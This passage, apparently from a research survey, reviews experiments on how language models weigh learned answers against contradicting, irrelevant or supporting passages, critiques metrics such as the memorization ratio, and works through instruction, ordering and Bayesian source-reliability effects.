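Here x is the prompt, V is the number of groups, and p(gᵥ | x) is the total probability of the answers in group v. If every answer means "Paris" and the group's probability is close to 1, the entropy is close to 0. If "Paris" and "Lyon" each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is about 0.69. For Llama-2 on temporal facts, the correlation between entropy and the size of the shift caused by the passage was effectively zero (0.003).

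An experimenter therefore cannot use semantic entropy to predict which answers will resist a passage. The consistency filter is still useful for confirming that the model has a learned answer at all. Facts that fail the filter are best reported separately, because a change in an already unstable answer cannot be attributed to the passage.

### Swapping one name in a real passage

The first widely used way to build a contradicting passage was to edit a true one. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used software to find questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, and to replace every occurrence of that answer in the passage with a random one of the same type. In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. In the edited passage, the United States declares war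 on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model still answers "Germany".

The method is precise and takes little effort, but it produces some odd text. Human graders found 84% of the edited passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. They identified the intended answer in 82% of the edited passages and 91% of the originals.

Longpre and colleagues mainly tested versions of T5, an older model that they trained further to answer questions from passages. A version trained on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, rarely gave the swapped answer more than half the time, and it gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases. A version trained on questions about news articles gave the original answer in up to 75%. To summarise such results, they defined the memorization ratio,

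M_R = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ),

where pₒ is the share of replies that give the original answer and pₛ the share that give the substitute. The ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion, on questions the models had seen in training or whose answers they had seen.

These results, which gave language models a reputation for sticking to learned answers, depend heavily on how the researchers trained T5. Many of the test questions came from the training set, so the model had recently been trained on the original answers. A search program had supplied the training passages, and some of them did not contain the answer, so the model could do better by learning to rely on memory. When the researchers trained T5 on more relevant passages, the ratio fell.

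They then added edited passages to the training set, increasing its size by about a quarter. The memorization ratio on training questions dropped from 29.5% to 2.6%. The extra examples probably taught T5 to take its answers from the passage, rather than making it doubt that the United States fought Germany.

The choice of questions causes another problem. Longpre and colleagues included a question if the model had answered it correctly with the original passage present, so the model may have copied the answer from the passage without ever having learned it. For questions whose answers did not appear in the training data, the ratio was only 1.5% even before the extra training. In many of those cases, the model probably had no learned answer for the new passage to contradict.

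The paper also tested a different kind of system, which can only mark a stretch of the passage as its answer, regardless of what it has learned. Its memorization ratio was close to zero, as expected, because the editing had removed the original answer from the passage.

### Writing a convincing passage from scratch

Xie and colleagues suspected that leftover details in edited passages revealed the edits. In one of their examples, London replaces Washington D.C. in a sentence about the capital of the USA, but the sentence still mentions the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." They instead chose an answer that contradicted the learned one and asked ChatGPT to write a complete passage supporting it. The new answer was correct when the learned answer was wrong, as with the producer of *The Cardinal*, and false when the learned answer was right. One of the false passages says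 that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, citing the French government's website and describing the royal palace there. A separate program then checked that each passage supported its answer, and its results matched human judgement on 99% of 200 examples.

The researchers gave eight models both kinds of passage. With edited passages, the models often kept their learned answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. With generated passages, they nearly always followed the text. *Three Regimes* reports that models followed the passage 96% of the time in this experiment. When the prompt contained two generated passages, the memorization ratio on PopQA ranged from 1.7% for Vicuna-7B to 15.8% for PaLM 2. The ratio was higher for most models on StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions require several steps of reasoning, and reached 44.9% for Vicuna-7B.

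Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model had kept its learned answer despite a generated passage. In 34 of them, the passage was ambiguous, the passage contradicted common sense, or the question hinted at the learned answer. Models therefore resisted clear, plausible passages less often than the raw figures suggest.

This comparison is better evidence about the effect of the passage than a comparison with T5, because it used the same models for both kinds of passage. But besides differing in coherence, the generated passages repeated the contradicting claim, gave reasons for it and cited authorities, any of which could have increased how often the models followed them. The prompt also included an instruction to answer from the supplied evidence, so a model could follow the passage without believing it.

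In one of their smaller experiments, the researchers gave ChatGPT one passage supporting its learned answer and one supporting a different answer. ChatGPT chose the learned answer 43% of the time. When the researchers cut the opposing passage down to its bare answer, that rose to 80%. When they cut down the supporting passage instead, it was 44%. ChatGPT needed an argument to adopt an unfamiliar claim, but a bare statement was enough for what it had already learned. Copying from the prompt would not explain this difference, because both answers appeared there each time. The difference suggests that the learned answer still influenced ChatGPT's choice, which would not have been visible in the single-passage test, where ChatGPT followed the passage nearly 100% of the time.

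Whether a passage creates a conflict also depends on how it departs from the truth. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, altered descriptions of living things by adding a false property, changing a true one or deleting it. The memorization ratio was mostly below 10% after an addition, but models could still draw on their learned answers in up to 60% of cases after a deletion. Deletions are a poor choice for a conflict test because leaving out a fact does not deny it.

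### Using real documents against wrong answers

A passage with a swapped name is normally false, and a generated one is artificial even when its answer is correct. People who connect a model to a search engine generally hope that a real, reliable document will correct the model's mistakes. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested this situation in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They asked questions without a passage and kept only those that the model answered wrongly. A second program removed answers that the document did not contradict, such as ones that were only too broad. They then supplied the real document and asked again. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but the document says cholera.

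Across six question sets, Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer in 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, Mistral-7B in 0.1% to 3.3%, and the larger Mixtral-8x7B in 0.1% to 6.2%. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models seldom ignore real documents that contradict their answers, and attribute this to the quality of the text.

Their selection of questions may also explain the low figures. A wrong answer is more likely than a right one to be a guess, and their procedure does not test whether the model gives the same answer when the question is reworded. They also chose the prompt that produced the most correct answers from documents, and it told the model to extract information directly from the text. The low figures are encouraging for anyone who wants to correct a model's errors, but they are weaker evidence of how a model would respond to a passage that contradicts something it has learned well.

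The researchers noticed that in the few cases where the model kept its wrong answer after seeing the document, the document often happened to mention that answer. For example, one document said that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. When asked who the main performer was, the model answered "Beyoncé" both without the document and with it. For Llama2-7B, the wrong answer appeared in 5% to 28% of all documents, depending on the collection, but in 32% to 88% of the documents that failed to change its answer. The researchers named this effect parametric bias.

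Two further experiments tested whether mentioning the wrong answer caused the failures. Blanking out the start of the wrong answer reduced the share of cases in which Llama2-7B kept it, but by no more than about 1.6 percentage points. Adding the wrong answer to the prompt had a larger effect, even though it followed the words "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, the share rose from 1.4% to 12.5%.

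The term for this effect suggests that what the model has learned distorts its reading, but copying could explain part of it, since any name in the prompt becomes a likelier answer. Putting a different wrong name in the same position would help separate the two explanations, because copying alone should make the model repeat that name about as often. Some failures may also come from poor reading. When the researchers blanked out the wrong answer, accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly in most datasets, so many of the affected replies had changed to another error.

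This effect could not appear in the name-swapping experiments, because the software removed every mention of the original answer. It could affect multiple-choice tests, which list the learned answer among the options. Researchers using real documents should search them for the learned answer and its other names, and separately analyse the documents that contain any of these.

### Irrelevant passages

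An experimenter asks the same questions after an irrelevant passage, similar in length and style to the contradicting one, to measure how many learned answers are lost merely because some text precedes the question. *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?* (2024) first records a model's answer about where the basketball player Julius Erving was born, then adds unrelated information.

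Cheng and colleagues measured the effect using facts that each model had already given correctly. Their multiple-choice questions included an "unknown" option, and the prompt invited the models to use their own knowledge. On one set of factual questions, irrelevant documents led OpenAI's o1 to choose "unknown" 6% of the time, GPT-4o 50% and Qwen2-7B 81%. The rate fell below 5% for all six models tested when the prompt told them to begin by stating what they knew, so they still had the facts. The figure of over 60% that *Three Regimes* takes from this work is for scientific knowledge, and the o1 result shows that it does not apply to every model and subject.

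Xie and colleagues found an even stronger effect. After one irrelevant passage, ChatGPT gave its learned answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72% of the time. "Uncertain" may have been the right reply, because the researchers expected a model to abstain when the evidence supported no answer. Llama2-7B gave its learned answer 6.3% of the time and chose an answer taken from the irrelevant text 92% of the time. When it was given two passages that contradicted its learned answer, its memorization ratio was 2.6%, so the contradicting passages reduced its learned answers only slightly more than the irrelevant one did.

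The loss is sometimes much smaller. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* reports an experiment with substituted sets of structured facts instead of ordinary prose. F1 fell by only 0.068 compared with the same questions asked without context, and two of the six models showed no loss. A new experiment needs its own irrelevant-passage control because a published figure for one model and format cannot replace it.

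### Supporting passages and harmless edits

A supporting passage, which states the learned answer, shows how well the model does when there is no conflict. In preliminary tests by Cheng and colleagues, models behaved consistently with and without such passages. If a model abandons "Paris" after reading that Paris is the capital of France, the cause is probably the test format or an unstable learned answer. Even after the strict filter in *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 chose the recorded answer in only 89% of multiple-choice questions when the passage supported it and the prompt asked for the model's own view. Some failures with a contradicting passage would therefore have occurred even without the conflict.

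Editing a passage can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. Longpre and colleagues tested this by replacing an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". The new passage didn't contradict the old answer, but at least 15% of T5's replies matched neither name. A researcher who tested only false substitutions might have blamed the contradiction for all such replies.

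### Invented names as a reading test

An experimenter also needs to know that the model can extract the answer from the passage. Questions about real facts cannot test this reliably, because the model may answer correctly from memory. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, removed the influence of memory by inventing names. They began with 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer, such as what the writer Mary Wollstonecraft fought for. The supporting passage says that she fought for women's rights, and the contradicting one says immigrants' rights. In the imaginary version, a people called the Zogloxians fought for women's rights, and the model must say what they fought for.

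All the models scored almost perfectly on the imaginary passages. On the contradicting ones, both versions of GPT-3.5 scored below 70% on F1, as did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts. The sentences were equally simple in both sets, so these models could read them, and the contradiction must have caused the drop. In 93% of the errors the model declined to answer, and in the other 7% it gave its learned answer. A researcher who counted only learned answers as resistance would have missed nearly all the effect. GPT-4 with the other prompt, Llama 2 and Mixtral showed almost no drop. ChatGPT's answers determined which questions were included, so Llama 2 and Mixtral may never have learned some of these facts.

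A model that understands plain statements may still misread hedged or hypothetical ones. Basmov and colleagues changed the passage to say that the Zogloxians "might have" fought for women's rights, or would have done so in a different society. The question then had no answer in the text, but the models often replied "women's rights" anyway. A model may therefore treat "London might be the capital of France" as a plain assertion, so the reading test should use the same grammar as the contradicting passages.

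*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes a related failure found by Chen and colleagues, who altered some passages so that they no longer supported an answer but still contained its name. The models usually gave that name anyway. A model that does this is picking out a likely name and may not have processed the passage's claim.

### Substitutes that nobody would believe

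Some of the contradicting passages should be obviously absurd. Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with ones of the wrong type, so that one passage has the United Nations guarding the gates of heaven. In *Task Matters*, one implausible passage attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. If a model follows absurd passages as often as believable ones, its answers probably reflect copying or obedience. If it follows only the believable ones, it is presumably comparing the passage with what it has learned. It may also be discounting the source as well as the claim, and this control cannot separate the two.

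When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a word or name, T5 still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions from its training set and on others with familiar answers. On questions with unfamiliar answers, the memorization ratio was low even for nonsensical substitutes. T5 therefore seems to have kept its original answer over an absurd passage mainly when that answer was well practised. An experimenter should test absurd and believable passages against the same learned answers, because a model's response to nonsense about an unfamiliar subject is weak evidence of how it evaluates a claim about a familiar one, such as France.

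### Counting replies that match neither answer

Like the formula that Du and colleagues use, the memorization ratio leaves out replies that give neither the learned answer nor the passage answer. Suppose an experimenter tests two models on 100 questions each, all of which passed the consistency filter. Model A gives 15 learned answers, 45 passage answers and 40 others, so its memorization ratio is 15 / (15 + 45), or 25%. Model B gives 5 learned answers, 15 passage answers and 80 others, so its ratio is also 25%. Both models give the passage answer in three quarters of the replies that the ratio counts, but A gives it in 45% of all its replies and B in only 15%.

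| | Learned answer | Passage answer | Neither | Memorization ratio | Following rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15 | 45 | 40 | 25% | 45% |
| Model B | 5 | 15 | 80 | 25% | 15% |
| Model A after rescoring | 18 | 50 | 32 | 26% | 50% |

The last row shows why someone should read the "neither" replies, since automatic scoring that requires an exact match can misclassify them. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such replies from their name-swapping test and found that three were the original answer in other words, such as "the astros" for the Houston Astros, and five were versions of the substitute. If Model A's 40 "neither" replies contained the same mixture, its corrected totals would be 18 learned answers and 50 passage answers.

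Nearly half of the 40 replies were new answers that matched neither the passage nor the original answer. For example, after reading a passage that said "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", T5 translated the name as "the oiled bird". The correct answer is "the crazy chicken". In such cases the passage disrupted the learned answer, but the model did not adopt the passage's answer either. A ratio that omits these replies does not measure that disruption.

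The omission also matters for newer models. In the study by Kortukov and colleagues, Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer in an average of 1.6% of cases, switched to the correct answer in 77.0% and gave a different wrong answer in 21.3%. The memorization ratio leaves out that last group, so it would be 2%. That makes it look as if the model follows documents 98% of the time, when the true figure is 77%.

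Suppose that in the irrelevant-passage control, Model A still gives 70 learned answers to the same 100 questions. With contradicting passages, it gave 15. So 85 learned answers disappeared, but about 30 of them would probably have disappeared after any text. The content of the contradicting passages can account for the other 55 or so, and some of those replies may still reflect copying or obedience to the prompt.

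## Changing the instruction and the order of the conversation

An experimenter can measure how much of a model's reply is obedience by changing only the instruction and keeping the model, question and passage the same. Suppose that, after the passage about France, the model replies "London" when the user asks for an answer from the document, and "Paris" when the user asks for the model's own knowledge with the document still in the prompt. The evidence was the same both times, so it cannot explain the difference. The first reply showed only that the model followed the instruction, and a following rate based on such replies measures compliance, not a change of belief.

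The opposite result, where the model answers "London" under both instructions, is harder to interpret. The passage may have changed the model's belief, or the model may have failed to follow the second instruction.

### The same passage under opposite instructions

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports this test on five models. The test used 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which ranged from 27 to more than 490,000. Each passage was a single sentence giving a randomly drawn wrong answer of the right kind. One names David Nutter as the director of *Supercock*, an obscure film that Gus Trikonis directed.

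The models first saw the sentence and the question with no instruction. For 100 of the questions, the researcher then added an instruction either to use only the document or to use the model's own knowledge and not the document. The table gives the percentage of replies that matched the passage.

| Model | No instruction | Only the document | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
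| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 100 | 70.8 |

Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini seldom gave the passage's answer when the user wanted the model's own answer, so their near-perfect following rates in the first column are almost no evidence of what they believe.

The breakdown by popularity implies that many of the models' other replies matched neither the passage answer nor the learned one, and that the last two columns leave these replies out. Claude gave the passage answer to 5 of the 100 own-knowledge questions, and 5 is 7.6% of 66, so about 34 of its replies must have matched neither. The same arithmetic gives about 18 for GPT-5.5 and 49 for Gemini. Some of these may be refusals or new errors, and some may be correct names that the scoring program missed because it ignored words of fewer than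 six letters. The instruction clearly stopped Gemini from repeating the passage, but Gemini gave a recognisable learned answer less than half the time.

The own-knowledge instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, so it both changed the task and gave the models a reason to distrust the document. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

One-sentence passages are unlike the documents people usually give a model. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used longer passages written like news reports. Its main set has 1,827 questions about events between January 2020 and April 2024. All five models tested on this set could have learned about those events in training. One question is whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020, and the false passage names Julian Castro.

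One study compared two prompts. The first told the model to use both sources and, if they conflicted, to give the answer it believed correct. The second told it to check that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then use it as the main basis for its answer. With the second prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini gave the false answer 87.0% of the time, up from 33.9% with the first, and GPT-5.1 gave it 74.8% of the time, up from 42.7%. The rates for three other models rose by 6 to 10 percentage points from about 80%.

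The prompt that asked for a check led to more false answers, but it also gave the passage priority. Lai and Huang tried to separate the two effects using 902 questions about more recent events. A prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check raised o4-mini's rate of false answers from 82.3% to 97.3%, and the prompt that did both raised it to 95.6%. The priority rule seems to have caused the rise, although the prompts also differed in other wording.

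A third prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first. On the main set, GPT-5.1 had answered 552 questions correctly under the first prompt and falsely under the second, and it answered 546 of these correctly under the third. For o4-mini, the figure was 611 of 707. The false passage was the same throughout, so in most of these cases it had not erased or replaced the learned answer, and the models had answered falsely under the second prompt because they were complying with it.

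The first prompt comes closest to asking for a belief, but DeepSeek-V3 still gave the false answer to 79.9% of all the questions, and to 91.6% of those it could not answer without a passage. These figures imply that it gave the false answer to about 63% of the questions it had answered correctly on its own. Llama 4 Maverick did so for about 70%. These models may have treated the passage as good evidence and changed their answers sincerely, or they may tend to repeat a document whatever the user asks. Lai and Huang counted a fact as known after a single correct reply, so a few of the original answers may also have been lucky guesses.

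### Asking for the answer before showing the passage

Changing the order of the conversation can also change the result. In a prior commitment test, the model first answers the question without a passage. Its answer stays in the conversation, and the user's next message gives the contradicting passage. *Three Regimes* compares this with a weaker version, in which a single user message quotes the model's earlier answer and then gives the passage. The table again shows the percentage of replies that matched the passage, and the last three columns split the prior commitment results by popularity.

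| Model | User quotes the answer | Prior commitment | Obscure | Middle | Famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 88.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 86.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.1 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 94.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 78.7 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 52.0 | 43.4 |

Claude followed a passage supplied on its own about 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so about 98% of the time. After the models had committed to an answer, those rates fell to about 85% and 84%. (The paper's discussion of safety gives GPT-5.5's rate for famous facts as 94.6%, but that is its rate for obscure facts.) DeepSeek's rate fell furthest, but a quarter of its replies matched neither the passage nor its learned answer, so it kept its learned answer only about 21% of the time.

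According to the paper, the quoted version fails because commercial models treat the quotation as something the user says, whereas an answer in the model's own turn creates a real conflict. That may be right, but the user's message in the prior commitment version also began with "New source disagrees", which pointed out the conflict, while the quoted version had no such statement. A fairer comparison would include those words in both.

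Copying is a weaker explanation here than usual, because the prompt in both versions also includes the model's earlier answer. When the user quoted that answer, GPT-5.5 still followed the passage 98.2% of the time, so having the answer in the prompt was not enough to make the model repeat it.

A model that has already answered may also resist contradiction because it tends to stand by what it has said, regardless of how well it knows the fact. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about the latitude of cities. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes, received advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and then gave a final answer. The researchers showed Gemma its first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other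 half, after recording the answer and the probability Gemma gave it.

When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time if the first answer was shown and 85.0% if it was hidden. Across all types of advice, the rates were 13.1% and 32.5%. Gemma's weights held the same information about the cities in both conditions, so greater knowledge of the cities doesn't explain why it changed its answer less often when the first answer was shown.

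A separate task tested whether Gemma was just copying its earlier answer from the conversation. Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but a correct one only 8.8% of the time, so it was still processing the question.

The experiment allows a comparison with ideal reasoning, because the advice had a stated accuracy. If the model's confidence in its first answer is p and the opposing adviser is right with probability r, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

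p′ = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r].

If the initial confidence is p = 0.8 and an adviser with accuracy r = 0.7 disagrees, the new confidence is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63, so an ideal reasoner would keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, it usually switched after such advice unless its initial confidence was above 0.96. Even when the adviser was right only 50% of the time, so that its advice should have changed nothing, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 0.77. Such a switch is poor evidence that the model weighed the new claim and came to believe it.

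Having the model answer before it sees the passage therefore adds a pull towards that first answer, so its resistance to the passage isn't simply evidence of a belief. A test without a first answer may exaggerate the effect of any contradiction. An experimenter could run both versions and add a third, in which the first answer is recorded but the model can't see it. The difference between the visible and hidden versions would show how much of the resistance comes from staying consistent with the first answer. But Gemma's task used advice about two numbers instead of a document, so the effect may be a different size with documents.

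### When a model uses a source it should ignore

A model may draw on what it has learned even when told to use only the document, or on the document even when told to use its own knowledge.

*Task Matters* tested both kinds of intrusion by building different tasks from the same facts. In an extraction task, the model had to copy the sentence that answers the question. In a context-only task, it chose from four answers using only the passage. In an own-knowledge task, the instruction was to ignore everything supplied and answer from its "own belief". Each task came with a passage that supported the learned answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly, as in the story of the dance party on Phobos.

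Qwen2.5-14B's extraction F1 scores were between 78 and 81 out of 100 for all three types of passage. But on the context-only task it was right 87% of the time with a supporting passage, 70% with a plausible contradiction and 42% with an implausible one. The model could find the relevant sentence, so poor reading is unlikely to explain the fall. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with supporting ones. The learned answer was among the four options and probably accounts for many of the errors, although the accuracy figures do not distinguish it from other wrong choices.

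On the own-knowledge task, the passage influenced the answers instead. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 89.2% with a supporting passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. Copying or disobedience alone would not explain why the plausible passage lowered accuracy so much more, since both passages contradicted the learned answer under the same instruction. GPT-5.2 was evidently sensitive to how believable the claim was. Each question has more than one defensible answer, so the plausible passage may sometimes have actually changed what the model would endorse.

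The researchers also weakened and strengthened the instructions to check whether the models were merely failing to follow them. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the own-knowledge task with a plausible contradiction stayed between 15% and 23%. On the context-only task, however, it scored higher with a plausible contradiction (54% to 58%) than with a supporting passage (44% to 46%). The main result was the opposite, with 29% for a plausible contradiction and 65% for a supporting passage. The evidence that Mistral's memory interferes with context-only tasks is therefore weak, although the paper concludes that the pattern held.

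Another task gave credit only for selecting both the learned answer and the one in a plausible passage that contradicted it. The five smaller models selected exactly those two options at most 2.1% of the time. However, the prompt asked them to combine their knowledge with the source and list every correct choice, without telling them to report a disagreement. A model that judged only one answer correct could have followed the prompt and still scored zero.

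Grading offers a clearer test. Developers often use one language model as a judge to grade another's answers against a reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the references with false ones. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference answer was the actor Bing Russell instead of the tiger Shere Khan. The answer being graded was also Bing Russell, so the judge should have accepted it. GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that the reference was wrong, and it rejected the answer.

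When GPT-4o graded answers to real search queries against randomly swapped references, it accepted answers that matched the reference only 26.8% of the time. With plausible false references, the figure was 71.2%. In the random-swap test, it also correctly rejected the true answer 92% of the time when the reference was false. If it had graded from memory alone, it would have accepted that answer. GPT-4o seems to have required an answer to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge.

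Lee and colleagues then used false references that matched the judge's own answers. The loss of accuracy almost vanished, which suggests the judges understood the task and had trouble only when the reference contradicted what they had learned. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced the loss caused by random swaps from 37.3 to 22.5 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step increased that loss to 40.3 points but reduced the loss for plausible swaps from 13.0 to 8.1.

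Intrusion of this kind is stronger evidence of stored knowledge than resistance without an instruction. When the user has not said which source to use, a model may reject a passage out of a general habit of doubting documents or correcting users, even if it knows nothing about the claim. A clear instruction to use the reference removes the reason for acting on that habit. If the model still rejects false references but accepts those that match its own answers, something it has learned about the subject must be affecting the verdict.

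Bratman argues that belief, unlike acceptance, does not depend on the task. A learned answer that affects the reply even when the task excludes it is more like a belief in this respect. But a strong verbal association could have the same effect, so this intrusion is better evidence that the model stores the information than that it believes it.

The absence of intrusion shows much less. GPT-5 accepted 98.7% of the matching answers in the test where GPT-4o accepted 26.8%. This is probably because GPT-5's training made it better at keeping to the reference, not because it stores less information about *The Jungle Book*.

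### Trained habits and well-known facts

If training can change how far a model relies on a document, following rates partly measure what developers have taught it to do. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, found that methods designed to make models more accurate also change this reliance. Some of these methods adjust token probabilities as the model writes, and others push its internal activations in a direction associated with true answers. Neither kind changes the model's weights, so they cannot add to what it has learned.

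The researchers applied the methods to two Llama 2 chat models, using questions with false premises. In one example, they stated that Stan Lee created the television programme *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the United States is German. They then asked for the official language of the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen. Stan Lee's wife was American, so a model that follows the premises should answer "German".

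Every method lowered the models' accuracy on the false-premise questions. The largest fall came from TruthX, which edits activations. It raised the smaller model's score on one measure of truthfulness from 37.6% to 54.2%, but cut the model's accuracy on these questions from 82.5% to 26.5%, a relative fall of 67.9%. The abstract gives the largest fall as 69.7%, but no figure in the paper's results is that high.

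Some of the lost accuracy may reflect a general decline in performance, since the questions take several steps and some of the failed replies ignored the required format. But Bi and colleagues also found that the methods, which left the weights unchanged, made tokens from the supplied premises less likely and tokens from the learned answer more likely. Extra training in honesty or factual accuracy also lowered the smaller model's accuracy, from 82.5% to between 50% and 59% in the three versions they tested. A model's preference for its memory or for a document is therefore partly a policy, which training can change separately from any particular fact.

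One can reply that policy is not the whole story, because models defend some facts more than others. In the prior commitment test, Claude followed the passage on 95% of obscure facts and 72% of famous ones. *Three Regimes* fits a statistical model to each system's replies,

log[p / (1 − p)] = α + β log(v + 1),

where p is the probability of following the passage, v is the number of monthly page views, and α sets the general level. For Claude, β is −0.39, so ten times as many page views reduce the odds of following the passage by about 59%. The estimate is negative for all five models, though the evidence for Gemini is weak. Popularity also mattered under the own-knowledge instruction, where DeepSeek gave the passage answer for 76% of obscure facts and 39% of famous ones.

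A fixed policy of deferring to documents would not produce this pattern. Training may have taught the models to defer unless they are confident, but that policy would need some internal measure of how well they know each fact. The policy would then set α, and the models' knowledge would cause the differences between facts.

This would also explain why popularity seems to make no difference when models read a lone passage. A given change in the odds has little visible effect on a rate near 100%. When GPT-5.5 had already committed to an answer, its following rate fell from 94.6% for obscure facts to 71.0% for famous ones. An equal change in the odds would lower its rate for a lone passage only from 99.3% to about 95%. The actual rate was 98.7%, which differs from that prediction by about five questions out of 150. Experimenters testing whether a learned answer still has any influence should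 therefore choose an instruction that keeps the following rate well away from 0% and 100%.

Page views are only a rough measure of what a model knows. Without a passage, the five models answered between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the "learned answers" they gave were wrong, and some were probably guesses. The researcher separated correct answers from wrong ones in the version where the user quotes the earlier answer. Only Llama was clearly less likely to follow the passage when its earlier answer was correct (57%) than when it was wrong (83%).

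Another problem is that random false answers may look more absurd when the subject is famous. One passage named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC, as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. The effect of popularity on Llama shrank by about half when the researcher removed the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted a lone passage. Most of the questions also concern films, books and other creative works, and the researcher tested no other dataset.

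Other experiments support the reply without relying on page views. Gemma's recorded confidence in its first answer predicted whether it would switch answers, even when it could not see the first one. When Lai and Huang asked models for the answer they believed correct, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer to 42.7% of questions about events it could have learned about and 92.0% of questions about events after its training. For o4-mini, the figures were 33.9% and 80.5%. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, but the gaps are large, and the instruction was the same for both. What these models had learned affected their answers, although a different instruction could hide most of that effect.

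## Separating doubt about the source from belief in the fact

Telling a model to give the true answer removes one reason for it to repeat a passage, but its answer still depends on its confidence in what it learned and on how reliable it treats the source as being. Bayes' rule shows how these two factors combine. If a passage says the capital of France is London, a model that still answers "Paris" may be confident in that fact or may treat the passage as unreliable. If it switches to "London", it may have been unsure about Paris or may treat the source as highly reliable.

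### One prior, two answers

Suppose a reader gives Paris a probability of 0.95 and London 0.001, then sees a passage that names London. The source is right nine times in ten. That isn't enough to work out what the reader should now think, because it also matters how the source goes wrong. Let t be the prior probability of the passage answer, r the source's accuracy, and m the probability that a mistaken source would give this particular answer. The new probability of the passage answer is

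tr / [tr + (1 − t)(1 − r)m].

If a mistaken source picks evenly among 1,000 wrong answers, m is 0.001. The probability of London then rises to 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0000999), or about 0.90, and the probability of Paris falls to just under 0.10. A source that errs at random would rarely name London, so the most likely reason for naming it is that London is the capital.

If a mistaken source would always name London, perhaps because it is repeating a popular hoax, m is 1. The probability of London then reaches only 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0999), or about 0.009, and the probability of Paris stays at about 0.94. The reader should now answer "Paris", despite starting with the same belief about France and the same estimate of the source's accuracy.

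The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published nearly the same calculation in 1814, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. If a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten reports which of 1,000 numbers was drawn from an urn, the report is true with probability 9/10. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness reports white, the probability is only 9/1008, because a witness lying about a black ball can only say white. Laplace also considered a witness with money on one of the 1,000 numbers, who would name it in one lie out of nine. When this witness reports that number, the probability is 9/120, so even a moderate bias towards one answer accounts for most of the fall from 9/10.

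When a question has only two possible answers, m is 1, as in the test where an adviser told Gemma which of two latitudes was right. A rational reader should therefore resist contradiction more on true-or-false questions than on open ones. This may partly explain why Xie and colleagues found more resistance on true-or-false questions, although those questions also required more reasoning.

The comparison between the two cities is simpler in terms of odds:

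new odds of London to Paris = old odds × r / [(1 − r)m].

The last term is the source factor, which measures how much weight the source's statement should carry. It is 9,000 for the source whose errors are random and 9 for the one whose errors always name London. The table adds two more readers.

| Reader | Prior odds for Paris over London | Source factor | Odds after the passage | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
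| A | 950 to 1 | 9,000 | 9.5 to 1 for London | London |
| B | 950 to 1 | 9 | 106 to 1 for Paris | Paris |
| C | 8,000 to 1 | 9,000 | 1.1 to 1 for London | London |
| D | 10 to 1 | 9 | 1.1 to 1 for Paris | Paris |

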